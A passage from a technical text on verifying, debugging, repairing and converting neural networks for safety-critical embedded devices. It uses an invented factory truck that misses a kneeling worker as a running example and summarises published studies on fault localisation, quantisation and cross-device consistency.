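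The tools differed in speed and in what they could check. Nnenum took less than a second for each property it could handle. But it accepted only one output, so the researchers had to split the network in two and could not check the fan speed and the mode together. They also had to translate the network by hand and leave out its final layer. PLCverif could express every property and worked on the code intended for the device, but took 41 minutes to check the fan-speed rule. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif until it becomes too slow, then switching to a specialised solver and checking the results in a simulator.

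Testing every input was also practical for this network. With temperatures rounded to one decimal place, there were 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and a test program ran them all in 288 seconds. A fourth sensor with 100 possible values would extend this to 8 hours, and a fifth such sensor would extend it to 33 days.

The network was a preliminary version, and according to CERN's presentation slides *BE ICS activities*, CERN had not put it into operation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues propose making verification part of training and repeating both until the network satisfies its properties. They also note that engineers have no settled method for repairing a network after a solver finds a counterexample.

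## Debugging a network: reproducing a failure, finding its cause and repairing it

Suppose a camera truck in use at a customer's factory drives towards a worker who is kneeling to cut the plastic wrapping off a pallet. A separate laser scanner stops the truck in time, and the customer reports the incident. According to the log, the network's score stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 for eight pictures in a row, below the threshold of 0.6.

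The camera truck's engineers can follow the same steps as the engineer who repaired the scanner truck's docking code, but they may find no faulty line of code, and their repair could make the truck fail to detect someone else.

### Repeating the decision and repeating the training

Repeating a single decision is usually easy. The weights are fixed and running a network like this one involves no random choices, so the same picture, model file and software should give the same score, apart from rounding. The engineers need the exact picture the network received, the camera settings, and the versions of the model and the resizing code. If the truck saved only the scores, they can ask someone to kneel in the same aisle, but that produces a different picture. If the same picture scores 0.2 on the truck and 0.7 on a workstation, the conversion of the model for the device may be the cause.

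Next, engineers simplify the failing case, for instance by covering parts of the picture in grey, cropping it or darkening it. If covering the shiny wrapping in grey raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7, reflections may be part of the cause. This is only a hint, since the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data.

The fault probably arose during training, and a training run is hard to repeat exactly. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (Ravi, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several sources of randomness. The software starts from random weights, shuffles the data and forms batches in a random order. Many programs also distort images or switch off neurons at random. Fixing the seed, the number from which a random sequence starts, makes these choices repeatable, but different libraries can produce different sequences from the same seed. Graphics processors (GPUs)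 add further variation because they perform many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions, which can change between runs, affects the rounding.

Ravi and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which repeated runs with the same data, code and hardware produced accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. A range that wide must include runs that failed to learn, so the accuracies of two successful runs would normally be much closer.

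The truck's engineers can train five more networks on the original pictures with different seeds and test each on the eight pictures from the incident. If all five miss the worker, the cause is probably the data or the network's design. If only one does, chance played a large part, and a network from another run might detect this worker but miss someone else.

In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) studied which information helps engineers reproduce a failure. They cite earlier work that found only 3% of the analysed bugs reproducible, but they reproduced 148 of 165 (90%). Their bugs came mainly from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Much of the difference may come from their effort. Fewer than one in ten of the code samples worked as posted, so the researchers added missing parts, replaced outdated functions, filled in settings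 and generated substitute data. One developer had complained of 13.9% accuracy but left out some of the training settings. The researchers tried common values and got the poor result in all five runs.

Among the reports for the bugs that were reproduced, 88% contained logs, 82% code, 77% information about the data, 58% the network's structure and 48% the training settings. For bugs involving the shape or format of the data, a description of the data was the most useful information. Shah and colleagues also asked 22 developers to reproduce two bugs each, and gave half of them hints about which information and edits to use. The developers with hints reproduced 22.92% more bugs and took 24.35% less time. These figures are rough because each group had only eleven people.

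Substitute data worked because most of these bugs were in the program. In one case, the researchers reproduced a network's failure to learn by training it on random numbers in the right format. But random numbers cannot reproduce the truck's failure to detect a kneeling worker, so for each release its developers have to keep the exact pictures and labels, along with the training code, settings, random seed, library versions and logs.

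### A mistake in the program, a gap in the data or a limit of the network

Several later studies classify faults with the *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) by Humbatova and colleagues. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its creators analysed 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues by hand, interviewed 20 developers, and checked the result in a survey of another 21. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five classes. The shares and general examples below come from Shah and colleagues, and the truck examples are invented:

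| Class | Share of bugs | General example | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 52.5% | unsuitable learning rate, wrong labels | annotators marked kneeling workers as "no person" |
| Model | 19.7% | too few layers for the task | the first layers shrink the picture until a half-hidden person disappears |
| Tensors (arrays of numbers) and inputs | 19.5% | colour channels in the wrong order | the camera code swaps red and blue |
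| API (the functions a library offers) | 5.3% | code written for an older version of a library | an update changes how the library resizes pictures |
| GPU use | 2.9% | faulty transfer of data to the GPU | part of each batch reaches the GPU as zeros |

The classes mix mistakes in the program with mistakes in the data. Wrong labels and a wrong learning rate, for example, both count as training faults. The difference matters for debugging. *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems* (Ben Braiek, 2022) points out that even a training program without bugs can produce an unreliable network if the data are unrepresentative or contain misleading patterns.

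*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) notes that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault in the system. For example, in a picture of 96 by 96 pixels, the visible arm of a worker behind a pallet may cover only three or four pixels. More training cannot restore the missing detail, so the truck would need a sharper picture or another sensor.

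The engineers can narrow down the cause by running the network on its own training pictures of kneeling workers. If the training set contains hardly any, the data have a gap. If it contains hundreds and the network gets them right, the pictures may be too similar, perhaps because they all come from one aisle. If the network gets these pictures wrong, the engineers should check the labels, then the training program, and then whether the network is too small.

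### Tools that look for mistakes in training programs

Researchers have built tools to find faults in the program automatically. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four that work in different ways.

DeepDiagnosis monitors a training run. The developer adds a few lines of code that send it internal values, such as the weights and the training error. It checks these for known symptoms, including neurons that have stopped responding and weight updates that have shrunk almost to zero. It then links each symptom to possible remedies, such as a different activation function.

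UMLAUT combines this kind of monitoring with checks of the network's structure. Its ten rules of thumb come from sources such as textbooks, courses and software documentation. One rule flags input data that the developer has not scaled to a standard range. Another flags an accuracy above 95% on held-out data after only three passes through the training data, which may be too high to be genuine.

NeuraLint checks a program without running it. It converts the code into a graph of layers and settings and applies 23 rules to the graph. One rule is that the starting weights in a layer must not all be the same, because the neurons would then all learn the same thing.

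DeepFD uses three machine-learning classifiers to recognise mistakes in a training program from statistics calculated when it runs. To train the classifiers, its developers took correct programs, inserted up to five known mistakes into each, ran all the versions and calculated 160 statistics from each run. DeepFD covers mistakes in the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimiser (the method for adjusting the weights), the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the activation functions.

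Humbatova and colleagues tested the tools on 22 faulty programs, 9 with real faults and 13 with faults that researchers had inserted. Recall is the share of the known faults that a tool names, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct:

| Tool | Recall, one known fix | Precision, one known fix | Recall, equivalent fixes | Precision, equivalent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
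| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The first two columns count a suggestion as correct only if it matches the fix already on record. This is too strict, because several fixes can be equally good. If a network learns too slowly, for example, the developer can raise the learning rate, train for longer or choose another optimiser, and all three may lead to the same accuracy. No requirement sets the learning rate at 0.001, whereas the scanner truck's stopping limit is required to be 2.0 metres, so 0.5 is wrong whatever else the program does.

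To find equivalent repairs, the researchers started from each faulty program and changed one setting at a time. They trained each variant ten times, continued from the best variants for up to 48 hours, and kept those that performed at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each inserted fault and 28 for each real one.

The improved scores are somewhat generous. The researchers calculated recall against whichever accepted fix best matched a tool's suggestions. The paper's main precision figure for DeepFD is 0.41, but the results for the individual faults average 0.37. The real faults also came from DeepFD's own benchmark. DeepFD does not identify which layer is at fault or whether to raise or lower a setting. For 20 of the 22 programs, UMLAUT recommended the softmax function for the last layer, but in 73% of these cases the layer already used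 it. The researchers left such messages out of the scores.

Newer tools cover more types of fault. Morovati and colleagues' tool, FL4Deep, also examines the data and the software used for deployment. In their test on 100 faulty scripts, it identified data problems with 84% accuracy and mismatches between the training and deployment libraries with 100% accuracy. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained DEFault on about 14,500 programs, most of them with inserted faults. On 52 real faulty programs from DeepFD's benchmark, it recognised about 94% as faulty and diagnosed the cause in about 63%. These figures are less certain because Humbatova and colleagues describe an earlier check of that benchmark in which only 9 of 58 faults were reliably reproducible.

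General-purpose coding agents may overtake these specialised tools. They already find almost every fault in short pieces of ordinary code. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) inserted 610 single-line faults into 144 Python programs, typically 8 to 19 lines long. Three agents that could read the code but not run it identified the right line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. However, each program came with a precise description of what it should do, and exactly one line was wrong. When a training program runs without errors but produces a mediocre network, the agent has no such description and no guarantee that only one line is wrong.

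Coding agents already debug training code in industry. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a system that agents operate in production at Amazon to check the training of large language models and trace failures to their causes. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, so a steadily falling training error did not mean that the run was correct. Checks that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to expose 29 of the 32 silent problems. These figures measure the system's checks, not how often an agent finds the right cause. The truck's developers could use the same idea, for instance by comparing their image-loading code with a slow but simple version.

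If the training program is correct but the data contain too few examples of kneeling workers, tools that look for bad settings will not find the cause. The engineers then have to examine the failures.

### Finding what the missed pictures have in common

One missed worker does not show a pattern. The engineers can collect more failures by running the network on recorded pictures and labelling the ones that look suspicious. If they find 600 missed people this way, somebody could look through all the pictures but may not notice which features affect the network's output.

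Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) for this problem and first described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). HUDD groups the pictures the network got wrong by how the network processed them. Two pictures with a kneeling worker at opposite edges share few pixel values, but the network may have gone wrong in the same way on both.

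HUDD first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it. In the simplest version, if two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a sum, the first receives three quarters of the score and the second a quarter. The result is a table of scores, or heatmap, for every internal layer.

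A clustering algorithm then puts the pictures with the most similar heatmaps into groups and repeatedly merges those groups into larger ones. An engineer looks at a few pictures from each final group and works out what they have in common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes a network that detects where a person is looking. In one of the groups found for that network, every picture showed a closed eye. For the truck, one group might show workers beside shiny wrapping, and another might show workers in front of the open loading door.

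HUDD also helps repair the network by searching a collection of unlabelled pictures for those closest to the groups. Engineers then have to label only these pictures before retraining the network.

*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) reports that its method identified all the distinct causes of error in tests on automotive networks. In experiments with simulated images, the images in a group had similar values for some of the simulator's settings. This was easy to check because the simulator recorded how it produced each image. A factory has no such record, and an engineer who inspects a group may not notice a cause that nobody has thought of.

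The group extended this work with IEE, a company that makes automotive sensors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes evaluations on seven networks defined with the company, including ones that detect gaze direction and head position. A second method, SAFE, groups the failing pictures by features that another, already trained network extracts, so it does not need access to the internals of the network being debugged. A third, SEDE, uses a simulator to generate images that resemble each group, then describes the dangerous conditions as rules about the simulator's settings. For the truck, such a rule might be "person's height below 0.9 metres and reflection brightness above 70%". Engineers can use it in a hazard analysis or a data specification more easily than they can use a folder of pictures.

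Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but a shared feature is not necessarily the cause. If most of the kneeling workers in a group are also next to shiny wrapping, the pictures alone cannot show which of the two matters. The truck's engineers can find out by staging 50 encounters of each kind:

| | No wrapping nearby | Shiny wrapping nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Standing worker | 0 missed | 1 missed |
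| Kneeling worker | 2 missed | 24 missed |

In this invented result, neither condition alone causes many misses, but the network misses nearly half of the workers when both occur. The engineers now know which pictures to collect. They still do not know which weights produce the error, but they do not need that information to repair the network by retraining it.

### Retraining or editing the weights

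The scanner truck's engineer could repair one line without changing the rest of the program. To repair the camera truck's network, engineers can add pictures of kneeling workers beside wrapped pallets to the training data and train again, either from scratch or from the existing weights (fine-tuning). Some researchers have instead tried to edit only the weights that seem responsible for the failure, which is closer to an ordinary code repair.

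You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. They sorted the methods by how much of the network they aim to change:

| Part of the network changed | Wrong answers repaired | Test images that went from right to wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
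| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The first percentage is a share of the errors, while the second is a share of the whole test set. In a test set of 10,000 images with 1,000 wrong answers, repairing 14.82% of the errors would correct 148 images, while breaking 1.94% of the set would create 194 new errors. The averages cover different networks, so they cannot be combined this way for any single network. But when a network is already accurate, even a small rate of new errors can cancel out a repair. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of these used methods that change the whole network.

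HUDD was among the better methods for improving accuracy. On a set of colour and black-and-white images, it raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, but the network's output went from right to wrong on 6.59% of the 10,000 test images (about 660). This was the highest share among the five networks, and the lowest was 0.18%. Retraining with HUDD also made every network less resistant to adversarial examples, possibly because it relied on a limited set of failing images.

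Repairs generally worked better on small networks. One method, Apricot, repaired over 70% of the errors in a small digit recogniser but only 2.62% in a larger network. This is mildly encouraging for embedded devices, whose networks have to be small, although recognising digits is much easier than an industrial task such as finding people in a factory.

In a study at Fujitsu, *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) trained a network on part of a collection of 10,186 car images in seven classes, then tried to repair certain errors by changing some of its weights without causing new errors. Their tool ranks the weights by how strongly a change in each would affect the error, and separately by how large a signal each carries. It selects the weights that rank highly in both lists for failing images, but excludes those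 that also rank highly in both for images the network gets right.

The tool then searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. A candidate scores points for images it repairs and for images that stay correct. In the strictest setting, a single new error reduces the score to zero.

The team tried 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling, but the network got some images wrong that it had previously got right. For cars seen from the front or back, they found settings that caused no new errors but hardly improved accuracy. When they required no new errors on either the training or the test images, there were very few repairs, sometimes one or none.

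The scoring also counted every repaired image equally, so the search favoured easy repairs. A repair to the truck's network could correct ten blurred pictures of standing workers and leave the kneeling worker undetected. According to an interview study cited by You and colleagues, industry has not adopted automatic repair methods, partly because practitioners doubt their effectiveness and fear side effects. Adding data and retraining remains more practical for the truck, provided the engineers check for new errors.

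### Testing for new failures

The engineers have to repeat every test on the retrained network and check which people it misses, not just its overall score. In the earlier test set of 2,000 pictures of people, the old network missed 20 people, all kneeling. Suppose the retrained network detects 15 of these but misses 7 people whom the old one detected. The detection rate rises from 99.0% to 99.4%, but if all 7 are carrying boxes, the repair has created a new hazard that the overall rate does not show.

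The engineers therefore compare the two networks picture by picture and list both the improvements and the new errors. They break the new misses down by posture, clothing, light and distance, and check for long runs, since six misses in a row could cause a collision. They also train several copies of the new network. If every copy misses the people with boxes, the added pictures are probably the cause. If each copy misses different people, the randomness of training is more likely the cause.

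The pictures from the incident go into the permanent test set and stay out of training, because a network could learn to recognise those eight pictures and still miss the next kneeling worker. The engineers also need pictures of other people kneeling beside other pallets, and a fresh test set that nobody has used to choose between repairs. You et al. criticise earlier studies for using test data during repair, which makes a method look better than it is. Even with no new misses in 2,000 independent encounters, the true rate of new misses could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. The decision on whether 15 repairs justify 7 new misses belongs in the truck's safety case.

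Another option is to keep the old network and combine it with the new one. You et al. tested several ways of averaging or reconciling the two networks' answers, and in the example they present, all of them reduced the side effects of the repair. A simpler rule for the truck would be to stop whenever either network's score passes 0.6. It would detect a person in every picture where the old network would have. However, it would also make both networks' needless stops, and running two networks takes about twice as long. At the 51 milliseconds per picture that David et al. measured for their faster version, two networks would need 102 milliseconds, just over the truck's limit of 100.

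## What changes when the model is converted for the device

The engineers have compared the retrained network with the old one on a workstation, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. But the truck will run a version that a converter has rewritten for its chip, and that version can give a worker a different score from the one the engineers saw in their tests.

### From the training software to the chip

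Conversion starts with export, which writes the network to a file as a graph of operations. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format for these files. The training software usually offers more operations than the device supports. In 2021, David and colleagues counted more than 1,400 operations in the training framework TensorFlow and about 130 in TensorFlow Lite, its version for phones and similar devices.

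The exporter therefore has to translate some operations into others. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) shows one PyTorch operation, which finds the largest number in each row, becoming two operations in ONNX. A translation can go wrong when two libraries differ in a detail. Suppose a filter moves across a picture two pixels at a time and needs one extra row and column of border. If the training library adds them at the top and left, but the device's library adds them at the bottom and right, the filter lands one pixel away from its position in training.

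The converter then optimises the graph. It removes operations that only training needs, calculates constant expressions in advance, and merges neighbouring operations (operator fusion). If one operation computes 2x + 1 and the next halves the result and adds 3, the converter can replace both with x + 3.5. The replacement is mathematically equivalent, but floating-point rounding may change the last digits of the result. A bug in the optimiser can do more damage, for example by discarding data that a later operation needs.

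After quantisation, the last step is for the compiler or runtime to select a kernel for each operation. A kernel is a routine that carries out the operation on a particular chip. Different kernels for the same operation may add numbers in a different order or round them at a different point. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) notes that deployment software often divides the work among the available processors while it runs. The same model file can therefore lead to different calculations on two devices.

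### Rounding to eight bits

Quantisation turns a number x into an integer q:

q = round(x/s) + z

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. A signed 8-bit integer must lie between −128 and 127, so the converter moves any value outside this range to the nearest limit. The formula s(q − z) approximates x. An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and Abushahla and colleagues report that multiplying 8-bit integers uses about 20 times less energy.

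Rounding two final scores with the same scale can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. A reversal comes from rounding inside the network. Suppose a network compares a score for "person" with a score for "no person". Its last layer adds two values, h₁ and h₂, to get the first score and uses a third value, h₃, as the second. With s = 0.1 and z = −128, the value 0.34 becomes 3 − 128 = −125, which stands for 0.3. The table shows the same calculation with two different scales:

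| | Exact | s = 0.1 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| h₂ | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| h₃ | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Person (h₁ + h₂) | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| No person (h₃) | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The original network detects a person. With the larger scale, the order reverses and the network no longer detects one, even though rounding changed h₁, h₂ and h₃ by only 0.04 each.

The converter chooses the scale by calibration, which means running a sample of pictures through the network and recording the range of values in each layer. The simplest method covers the whole range. An 8-bit integer has 255 steps, so a largest value of 25.5 gives a scale of 0.1. If only one picture, which had glare, produced that value and the others stayed below 12.75, leaving that picture out would give a scale of 0.05 and the right decision in the example. But the converted network would then cut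 off every value above 12.75, which could spoil its scores for pictures with glare. Abushahla and colleagues describe other methods that minimise the average error or ignore a small share of extreme values.

The calibration pictures therefore affect which people the truck detects. The developers need to choose these pictures as carefully as the training pictures and keep them with the release.

### How many decisions conversion changes

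Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured this effect on four public image classifiers and one public model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Rane converted them with ExecuTorch, LiteRT (the successor to TensorFlow Lite), ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, following each converter's documentation, then compared every converted model's decisions with the original's. The image classifiers were tested on 7,854 images and the sentence model on 1,938 sentences. All versions received the same input arrays, so differences in image resizing could not affect the result.

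All 34 strict 32-bit floating-point conversions kept every decision. "Strict" excludes TensorRT's default setting, which allows a less precise number format for some multiplications and changed nine decisions of one image classifier. The 8-bit versions changed far more. These are some of the results for images:

| Network | Converter | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
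| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 |
| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy test would catch the worst of these failures, which occurred in the two networks designed for small devices, but it would miss the changes in the second row. The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 classified about 320 of the 7,854 images differently from the original. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so the number of correct answers fell by only 12. The remaining 100 or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

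Rane also built the same 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with ONNX Runtime, using different samples of 256 calibration images. The two versions disagreed on 3.44% of the test images, almost as often as the first disagreed with the original model. A manufacturer who repeats a conversion with new calibration images may therefore get a noticeably different model from the same weights.

When a conversion preserved accuracy, most of the labels that changed were for images on which the original network's top two scores were close. In one typical case, the original network gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and the LiteRT version ranked the spaniel first. Rane had predicted that a small gap between the top two scores would identify the images whose labels were likely to change under every 8-bit recipe. That prediction was wrong for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, because conversions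 that badly damage a network also change labels it had assigned with high confidence.

Rane proposes a check that uses these near ties. Before conversion, developers run the original network on a pool of pictures (2,000 in the study) and keep the 200 with the smallest gap between the top two scores. They flag a conversion if it changes any of these 200 decisions. The check flagged all 40 image builds and all 6 text builds that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test. It raised no false alarms on the 35 floating-point conversions that changed no decisions. The same rule applied to 200 random inputs caught 95% of the image builds and 67% of the text builds.

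The check has limited value as a simple alarm for 8-bit models, because even the best of the main image recipes changed 2.4% of decisions, so it would flag them all. It is more useful for comparing conversions, since ranking the builds by the share of the 200 inputs whose decisions changed gave almost the same order as the full test. The experiment ran on desktop processors with the desktop kernels of ExecuTorch and LiteRT, and the kernels on a phone or an industrial chip may round differently.

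For the truck, the developers would select pictures with scores close to the threshold of 0.6. They should take them from many encounters, because a small shift in scores can affect every picture from one approach. If the original network gives a kneeling worker scores between 0.61 and 0.63 and the converted one gives scores between 0.57 and 0.59, the truck no longer detects that worker in any of the pictures.

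### The same model on different chips

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, kept the converted model fixed and changed the hardware. The study covered seven classes of hardware, including small and desktop processors, graphics processors and specialised accelerators. In the main comparison, pairs of devices classified the same 1,000 images with the same 8-bit ResNet-50, including its scales:

| Devices compared | Same integer kernel | Same answer, 32-bit floating point | Same answer, 8-bit |
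|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | no | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and desktop processor | no | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and desktop processor | no | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson graphics processor and Jetson processor | no | 1,000 | 961 |

Even with integer arithmetic, different kernels can produce different results from the same inputs, and later layers carry these differences forward. The kernels multiply and add the integers exactly, but they then have to scale the large sums back to eight bits, which they can do in different ways. A kernel that rounds 2.46 once gets 2, while one that first rounds to 2.5 and then to a whole number gets 3.

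Shin concludes that two devices agree on every input only if they share an integer kernel. The evidence that devices sharing a kernel agree comes from a single pair, and Shin tested only one unit of each kind of device. The software versions also differed between devices, although the pair that agreed completely used different versions too.

A possible remedy is to restrict the scales to powers of two, so that rescaling becomes a bit shift. In earlier work by Chen, this made two kernels on one graphics processor produce identical results. When Shin tried it on the desktop processor and the Raspberry Pi, the number of images on which they agreed fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded. The coarser scales made the differences between the kernels larger.

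Specialised accelerators can cause a more serious problem, because their software may need to quantise the network itself. Shin gave an already quantised ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's tools, which compiled and ran it without an error but ignored its scales. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The compiler for a DEEPX accelerator rejected the same kind of model. Both companies' own quantisation worked, with accuracies of 73.5% and 76.6%. Rejection is much safer for the truck, because nobody can ship a model that does not compile.

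If a shortage forces the truck's manufacturer to switch to another chip halfway through production, the engineers have to repeat the tests of the network's decisions, even if the model file stays the same. They also need to measure its speed again, because the 8-bit model ran up to 2.1 times faster than the floating-point one on some of Shin's processors and up to 1.8 times slower on others.

### Faults in converters and runtimes

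Most of the differences described so far come from rounding by software that works as its developers intended, but converters also contain ordinary bugs. Jajal and colleagues examined 200 resolved reports about the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. They traced 74% of the failures to the step that replaces one framework's operations with another's. The converter crashed in 56% of cases and produced a model that behaved incorrectly in 33%.

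Those shares cover reported failures, so they are weak evidence of how often conversion fails. The researchers also converted existing and randomly generated models and compared their outputs before and after. They found incorrect behaviour in 20 of 1,605 existing models (about 1%) and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). No single operation explained the errors, but they seemed related to unusual sequences of operations. The truck's developers can therefore lower the risk by choosing a common network design.

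Some mistakes arise in the code around the converted model. Rane notes that one of LiteRT's recipes returns 8-bit integers, which the application has to convert back into scores. Suppose the truck's network encodes scores with s = 1/256 and z = −128, and a programmer compares the integer directly with the stopping threshold of 0.6. A score of 0.55 becomes 141 − 128 = 13, which exceeds 0.6, so the truck stops. This mistake effectively lowers the threshold to about 0.5, so the truck makes more needless stops, but the software doesn't crash. If the network instead scored how clear the path was, the same mistake would let the truck drive with weaker evidence that the path was clear.

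*Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for faults in the software that runs networks inside two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The tool takes networks that these systems use, replaces some of the operations and reassembles the parts into new networks. It runs each new network in a training framework and in the vehicle's software, and reports crashes, invalid numbers and outputs that differ between the two by more than 0.1.

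In six hours of testing on Apollo, the tool found 16 crashes and 21 or 22 cases of invalid or inconsistent output (the paper gives both totals). The breakdown by cause adds up to the higher figure:

| Symptom | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | fault in optimisation | 4 |
| Crash | function missing from the vehicle's software | 4 |
| Crash | too little memory | 3 |
| Crash | incompatible settings | 3 |
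| Crash | other, such as mismatched driver versions | 2 |
| Invalid or inconsistent output | operation implemented differently | 10 |
| Invalid or inconsistent output | loss of precision | 9 |
| Invalid or inconsistent output | random variation | 3 |

On Autoware, Zou and colleagues found nine crashes, five of them caused by lack of memory, and 16 cases of invalid or inconsistent output. Apollo's developers had confirmed ten of the crashes in Apollo when the paper appeared. The inconsistent outputs may come from fewer faults than the count suggests, because every network that triggered one was counted as a new bug. The networks were also deliberately unusual, so the counts do not show how often a normal product would fail.

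### Finding the layer where the results diverge

If the same picture scores 0.7 on the workstation and 0.2 on the truck, the scores alone do not show where the fault is. Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing the two calculations at intermediate points.

They first check the input by saving the array of numbers that the network receives on the truck and giving it to the original network on the workstation. If the score there also drops to 0.2, the fault is in the code that prepares the picture, not in the conversion. That code may have swapped red and blue. Even small differences in it matter. In one of Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping images changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantisation did.

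If the original still gives 0.7, the engineers run the same array through every intermediate version of the model:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, floating point | 0.70 |
| Exported, floating point | 0.70 |
| Optimised, floating point | 0.70 |
| 8-bit, on the workstation | 0.69 |
| 8-bit, on the truck | 0.20 |

In this invented case, export, optimisation and quantisation work, and the problem appears only on the truck. The engineers then record the output of each layer in the last two versions. For each layer they calculate the largest difference as a share of the layer's normal range. They also run each layer on the truck separately, with the workstation's values as its input, to distinguish a new error from one that an earlier layer passed on:

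| Layer | Difference in the full run | Difference with the workstation's input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.5% |

Layer 4 shows the largest difference but works correctly when its input is correct. Layer 3 is faulty, so the engineers check its weights, scales, border handling and kernel. Replacing the chip maker's fast kernel with a plain one would show whether the kernel causes the fault.

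Fusion can complicate this comparison by merging several layers into one, so the engineers may have to switch it off or compare only the points that exist in both versions. They also have to copy each layer's output before the next layers overwrite it, because a microcontroller reuses its memory.

The method works best for a defect that causes a sudden jump. Ordinary rounding adds a little error in every layer, and across 21 layers Shin found essentially no correlation between a layer's quantisation noise and the change in accuracy. When Rane kept one type of operation at a time in floating point, no single type repaired more than 61% of the changed decisions in any image classifier. On ResNet-50, choosing new calibration images repaired 41%. When many small errors cause the change, engineers can try different calibration images, keep several layers in a more precise format or include the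 rounding in training.

### Back-to-back tests on the target

Engineers who generate control software from diagrams already check such translations with back-to-back tests, in which they give the same inputs to the original model and the generated program and compare the outputs. For the truck, the generated program should run on the target, which is the actual chip with the product's runtime software.

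The test needs a tolerance, and common choices vary widely. Jajal and colleagues limited the largest difference between outputs to 10⁻⁷, a value taken from PyTorch's export tool. They note that another testing tool uses 10⁻³, and Zou and colleagues used 0.1. The strictest limit would reject some harmless conversions. The largest difference among Rane's 34 strict floating-point conversions was 4.5 × 10⁻³, which is 45,000 times that limit, yet none of them changed a decision. A difference of 0.1 could turn a score of 0.65 into 0.55 and prevent the truck from stopping.

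The truck's developers can set a tight tolerance for the floating-point export, where a large difference suggests a bug, and judge the 8-bit version by its decisions. They run the whole labelled test set on the target and list every person the original network detected but the converted one misses. They also check for six misses in a row, as they did after retraining. At 51 milliseconds per picture, one board could process a day's 288,000 pictures in about four hours.

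A workstation program that imitates the chip can speed up this work if it reproduces the chip's integer kernels exactly. Developers can check this by comparing its output with a real board's on a sample of pictures. Mathematical proofs about the original network also may not hold for the converted one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore translates networks into C code and checks whether known counterexamples still violate the requirement in that code.

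Like other differential tests, a back-to-back test cannot reveal errors that both versions share, so the labelled test set is still needed. The failure rate measured with the converted network is the one that matters for safety.

### Qualifying the converter

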